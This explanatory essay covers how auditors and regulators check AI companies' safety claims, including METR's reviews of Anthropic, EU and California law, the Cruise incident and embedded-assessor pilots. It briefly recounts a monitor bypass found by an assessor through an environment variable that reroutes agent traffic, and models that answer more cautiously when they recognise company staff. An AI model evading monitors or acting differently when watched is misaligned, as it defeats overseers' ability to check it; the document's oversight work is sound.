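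In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined part of the August report. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only a finished report can test its reasoning far more easily than its evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

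METR had much more information for its review in November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR information from 12 August to 29 October, including scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's fuller list, which also includes data on training compute and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

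The dispute concerned a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises as having two parts. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that AI automation is the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving a personal view.

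According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI in its public report in August, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

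METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In the same week, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed it.

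This part of the dispute is about whether a company applied its own rule, and the answer depends heavily on the rule's wording. Rule A's threshold of €500 works because the payment provider records an exact amount, but there is no such record of the speed of AI research. In METR's main analysis, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A reviewer who has only the index should call the question undecidable. The policy also covers what Anthropic expects, which depends on its forecasts, so two reviewers with the same measurements could disagree.

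Outsiders cannot easily check METR's wider assessment either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where redactions affected them, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

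METR's November work was about the pace of research, so a reviewer would need different records to establish whether Anthropic's safeguards had operated as its rules required. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, points out that Anthropic used its August report to disclose an eleven-month gap involving a classifier, which it had not noticed earlier, and worsened its previous rating of chemical and biological risk. A reviewer could have read every earlier argument for that rating without discovering the gap. To find it, the reviewer would have had to compare the classifier's records, month by month, with the traffic it was supposed to screen.

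## What regulators and auditors can demand and verify

METR could examine only what Anthropic agreed to share. Some laws entitle a regulator to a company's records without the company's consent. Few of those laws also require a safety case, so a company may have to keep a log without having to explain what the log proves.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Refunds are not on the list, so the AI Act does not oblige the retailer to keep its decision log. If the retailer built a similar agent to rank job applicants, four articles would matter most:

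| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system's maker | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | The system's maker | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | The organisation using the system | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and report risks and serious incidents |
| 72 | The system's maker | Follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use |

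Under Article 12, the recorded events must help people identify risks, notice major changes to the system and monitor its operation. The article lists exact fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. Makers of other systems choose their own fields. The hiring agent's log might therefore satisfy Article 12 without naming the manager who approved a rejection. An auditor then could not tell whether the company had followed a rule requiring that approval.

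Six months is also a short time, because an auditor who arrived in January to review the previous year might find no logs from before July. A national authority that gives its reasons can demand the logs under Article 21, but only those the maker controls.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act and postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for listed uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

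For high-risk systems, the Act requires logs, and the maker has to identify risks, reduce them, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and document all this. It doesn't require anyone to write a safety case, an argument connecting the evidence to a claim that the system is safe or that its rules were in force while it ran. The hiring company could hand over a complete set of documents and logs and leave the authority to work out whether they support each other.

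Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has published for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, and according to the European Parliament's timeline, the rest were still under development. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging that its sponsors circulated as a draft in 2025, therefore doesn't yet carry that presumption. A company can still use it as a checklist, along with the Singapore Consensus, which lists auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

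### Powers over general-purpose models

The EU has stronger powers over the companies that make general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the refund agent. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, explains that the European Commission has been able to use three of them since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office:

- **Article 91:** demand documentation and other information;
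- **Article 92:** evaluate the model itself;
- **Article 93:** request corrective measures.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request any information it needs to assess compliance, and a company that gives an incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine. If the answer isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Measures under Article 93 can go as far as withdrawing the model from the market.

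These powers would help the retailer only indirectly. The Commission could find out how the supplier tested the language model, but the supplier does not have to record each refund that somebody else's agent pays.

Much also depends on what the supplier chooses to disclose. Most enforcement runs through a voluntary code of practice, and Martino Lena objects that the code lets providers define what is relevant and how to describe it. For example, when OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model was able to help but unwilling. It was defensible to risk overstating the model's abilities rather than understating them, but the choice read like a technical detail. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code also calls for "appropriate"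 access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means.

### California's "trust but verify"

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. The law does not require a safety case or a log of individual actions.

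According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to verify what the companies claim. This approach is meant to produce evidence for later laws, since regulating too early could entrench bad rules. The report also concludes that California will need to strengthen the system of evaluators and assessors that verification depends on.

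Critics think regulators mostly lack ways to verify compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement would have to start from press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

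SB 53 comes close to covering the claim "governed as intended" by prohibiting a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it has followed its own framework. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This exception could favor companies that keep no logs of their compliance, since they can more easily plead an honest mistake than a company whose logs contradict its statement. A company that redacts its published documents must keep the redacted information for five years, so an investigator can ask for it later.

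### Cars that need both

In automated driving, regulators demand both recorded data and evidence that the system is safe. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane without the driver steering. Each car must record when the driver switches the system on or off, and when the system prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The record must include the time and the software version, much as the retailer's decision record includes the version of Rule A, and it must survive a crash and resist tampering. The manufacturer must also provide documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk, which the approval authority audits.

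A broader draft UN regulation would cover automated driving systems in general and require an explicit safety case. Manufacturers would also have to pass an audit of their safety management, record specified events in each vehicle and report on safety in service. A UN working party endorsed the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. New UN regulations take effect about six months after the countries involved are notified, so this one would start around January 2027 at the earliest.

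| Rules | Log of what the system did | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required, from December 2027 at the earliest | Not required |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Not required for each action | Not required, though the voluntary code asks for some justification |
| California SB 53 | Not required | Not required |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Required | Audited safety documentation |
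| Draft UN regulation on automated driving | Required | Required |

Each requirement makes the other more useful. If a safety case claims that the car always gives the driver ten seconds to take over, an investigator can use the recorder's data to disprove that claim. With the recorder alone, the investigator might learn that the driver had four seconds but not whether anyone had promised more.

### What Cruise left out

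A good recording is little help to a regulator who sees only part of it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. Its cameras and sensors recorded the whole event.

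Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order of 24 October, the video that Cruise presented ended when the taxi first stopped. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that connection problems had probably interrupted the playback, and that the Cruise staff at the meeting had never mentioned the dragging.

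Cruise's written reports to the federal road safety agency also left out the dragging. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty. Two months later, in an agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

The DMV got the wrong impression from unaltered footage that was missing its end, so a check that the footage was genuine would have passed. The DMV needed to set the start and end of the recording itself, for example by requesting everything the taxi recorded from 30 seconds before the first impact until the engineers switched it off. Cruise's staff might still have had the same connection problems, but the DMV would have noticed that the recording was too short.

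### An auditor visits the retailer

Suppose an outside auditor arrives at the retailer in April to test the claim that Rule A governed every refund above €500 from January to March. The retailer has emailed the auditor the log's latest hash each night.

The auditor first has to choose which refunds to inspect closely. With the retailer's permission, it asks the payment provider to send the quarter's statement directly, a procedure that auditors call external confirmation. The statement lists 603 large refunds, and the auditor picks 60 at random. If it had drawn the sample from the retailer's log, it could not have picked any of the three refunds that the log lacks. Drawing from the statement gives it a chance of

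1 − (543 × 542 × 541) / (603 × 602 × 601) ≈ 27%

of picking at least one of them. That is too low to rely on, so the auditor will also match all 603 refunds to the log.

The auditor then uses a read-only account to search the decision log, the approval system and the warehouse's access log. It declines the retailer's offer to export the records, because an engineer's query might leave some out, even by accident. It writes down each query and how many records came back. For the decision log, it takes the whole quarter, since it needs every record to recalculate the hash chain. The recalculated hashes match those in the nightly emails, so nobody has changed a record since its hash was sent.

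The auditor compares the log with the statement and finds the three unlogged refunds of 17 March. An engineer blames the old retry function. The auditor reads the code to see whether this is plausible, then asks the payment provider to list every refund paid with the old credential, whatever the amount, and to confirm that the credential no longer works. Store credit needs a separate check of customers' account balances.

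Next, the auditor runs its own program, written from the signed text of Rule A, on the 600 refunds in the log. Its results match the retailer's: 585 comply, 4 violate the rule and 11 are undecidable. The settings history shows the Saturday in February when the enforcement point was in "observe" mode. For the 60 sampled refunds, the auditor also looks up the original order and the screen that the approver saw.

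The auditor chooses Maria Keller from the approvals in the sample, speaks to her without her manager present, and has her handle a test request. It asks whether colleagues ever use her login and what she checked before approving the €620 camera refund, then looks for her visit in the warehouse's access log. An interview is weak evidence that a control worked all quarter, but the auditor can learn from it which approvals to examine. Keller might mention, for example, that the evening shift approves whatever is left in the queue before going home.

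The finding could read:

> From 1 January to 31 March, the payment provider paid 603 refunds above €500 for the agent. Records show that a named employee approved 585 of them before payment. Four had no approval before payment. Another 11 have approvals that do not name the approver. The remaining three have no decision record, and the retailer has produced no approval for them. The evidence does not support the claim that Rule A governed every large refund.

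The auditor would add the cause of each failure, what the retailer has done about it, and anything outside the audit's scope, such as store credit if the auditor could not obtain the balances. The auditor should also report that the exceptions procedure does not specify when the five working days for a review begin.

Most of this work loses its value if the retailer selects the data:

| Step | If the retailer selects the data |
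|---|---|
| Choose the sample | **Fails.** All 60 refunds could come from the 585 that comply. |
| Fetch the records | **Fails.** The auditor cannot tell what the export left out. |
| Verify the hashes | Works for the records supplied, but cannot rule out payments that never entered the log. |
| Compare with the payment provider | **Fails** if the statement passes through the retailer, which could remove the same three refunds. |
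| Rerun the check | Gives correct verdicts on the refunds supplied, but no rate for the quarter. |
| Interview an approver | **Fails** if a manager picks and briefs the employee. |
| Write the finding | Can cover only the records supplied. |

The auditor can insist on choosing which refunds to examine without suspecting the retailer of dishonesty, because an employee asked for "some typical refunds" will naturally pick tidy ones.

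### Documents, secure rooms and desks inside the company

The refund audit needs a few days of read-only access. AI developers are harder to examine because their systems are larger, change constantly and contain valuable secrets, so outsiders have tried several forms of access.

Documents are the easiest evidence to provide. A reviewer can use them to test an argument, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports, but sees only what the company wrote down. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents are as useless as none if auditors can't talk to the people who do the work.

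A secure room lets outsiders inspect material that the company won't send out. Companies planning a merger use "clean rooms", where software logs every visit and nobody may remove anything. Charnock and colleagues, in their study for the research organisation GovAI, also describe European Central Bank inspections, for which the inspected bank must provide lockable offices and read-only access to the relevant systems. The two arrangements differ in who selects the evidence. The company decides what visitors see in a clean room, while an inspector with access to the live system can look for material the company left out.

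Embedded assessors go further by working inside the company, with access to its systems, staff and documents. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic, attacking part of the system that monitors its internal agents. Changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts, made an agent's traffic look as if it came from a different tool, so most of the monitoring no longer applied to it. METR considered this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. As with the retailer's old payment route, the control worked on whatever reached it, but an agent's traffic could bypass it.

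A second assessment showed how much work this can take. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days on site but needed six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to review, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 and were often unreliable. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

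Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors stay continuously, have the same access as employees who do similar work, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They list three areas to start with: monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, and the models' alignment. The limits on agents are closest to Rule A. An assessor would check whether people follow the rules for isolating agents, how agents obtain wider permissions, and who approves them. As of September 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial in that area, so the pilots had not yet tested the type of assessment that would best support a claim that rules were in force.

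### OpenAI's first assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of these organisations have described their terms.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will look for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, during training, in tests and in internal use. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

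Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce's staff get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with transcripts, selected tests and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI also approves the individual assessors, can request redactions of non-public information, and has barred Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

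Transluce writes that the access in the pilots is not comparable to the "employee-level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short. The criticism seems fair when the programme is measured against that promise. The pilots are still a real improvement on earlier practice, when outsiders mostly tested finished models through an external interface, and both parties intend a broader assessment in early 2027.

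This arrangement still falls short of the refund audit's standard because OpenAI selects much of the data. Transluce's best safeguard is its right to report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. An auditor of the retailer working under such terms could at least report that it asked for the payment provider's statement and did not receive it, and most readers would draw the right conclusion.

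An arranged visit also gives a company time to tidy up, and nuclear safeguards inspectors and food hygiene officers sometimes arrive unannounced for this reason. An auditor who announced a visit for a Tuesday would have found the retailer's enforcement point in "enforce" mode and learned nothing about that Saturday in February. Charnock and colleagues note that surprise visits are harder at an AI company, which may need time to vet people and prepare devices. An auditor with standing read-only access could check the mode on any day without visiting.

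### Is the tested system the one in use?

An auditor may test one version of a system while customers use another. Each of the retailer's decision records identifies the model, prompt and tool versions used, so an auditor can compare them with the versions tested. The comparison is reliable only if the retailer's software records the versions accurately.

Outsiders can sometimes check which software a system is running. Apple runs AI requests from its phones and computers on a service called Private Cloud Compute, and publishes a fingerprint of each version of the service's software in a public log. A customer's device sends data only to a server whose hardware attests that it is running a logged version. Researchers can then inspect the same software that customers rely on. A similar arrangement could cover the enforcement point, though it would not prove that the software was any good.

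Few AI services offer this, so a simpler check is to use the service as an ordinary customer would. An auditor could order goods, return them and compare the agent's behaviour with the test results, but the account must not look like an auditor's. Krywko reports that when Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied who appeared to be asking, models gave somewhat more cautious answers to people they took for AI company employees. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their reasoning that they have recognised someone, which makes the difference harder to spot.

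### Secrets, salaries and access

Companies have good reasons to keep some records confidential. The retailer's log contains personal data, and a description of a weakness in the enforcement point could help a thief. An AI developer's training methods would be valuable to its competitors. To protect such information, Charnock and colleagues suggest having assessors use company-managed devices, limiting what they can take away, and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait one year before working for a bank they examined.

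*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. That delay makes sense for an unsecured payment route, but less sense for the fact that four refunds went out without approval in the first quarter. Nobody can change that number and publishing it wouldn't help a thief, so withholding it only protects the company from embarrassment. An assessor should therefore publish the count at once, even if the technical explanation has to wait.

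Redaction raises the same problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised embedded assessors the right to publish. Under that promise, the company could still remove sensitive material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law quoted by Krywko, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Assessors can partly remedy this by reporting whether each redaction affects the conclusions, which both Transluce's terms and the GovAI study provide for. Companies also worry that courts could make them hand over assessors' reports. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered it to hand over a consultant's report on what had gone wrong. This worry could lead a company to ask for less thorough reports.

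The retailer pays its auditor, who would like to be hired again next year. Transluce has avoided that pressure by taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and workspace. But an unpaid assessor still depends on the company for access. If Transluce's first report is harsh, OpenAI could choose another assessor for the next phase, and few other companies could give Transluce access to frontier models. Daily contact adds another pressure. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends.

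Rotating assessors can reduce the risk that friendships with company staff bias their findings, but each new assessor has to learn the systems again, and few organisations have qualified staff to spare. Charnock et al. propose that the assessors' colleagues outside the company review the findings, which takes fewer resources. They also want assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, keep editorial control and refuse payments that depend on the result.

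The GovAI study suggests that a contract could reassure companies that fear bad publicity by letting them withdraw before the assessor publishes. This option would undermine the study's others. Suppose ten companies agree to assessments on those terms and the four with the worst findings withdraw. The public would see six fairly good reports and might conclude that the industry follows its rules. A contract with such a clause should also require the assessor to announce the assessment at the start and any withdrawal when it happens.

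Requiring audits by law could make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, since a company could no longer avoid an audit by not inviting anyone. Illinois requires an annual audit, but the developer still hires the auditor. If a regulator chose the auditor and collected the fee from the company, the auditor would have less reason to please the company. The auditor would still need direct access to the records.
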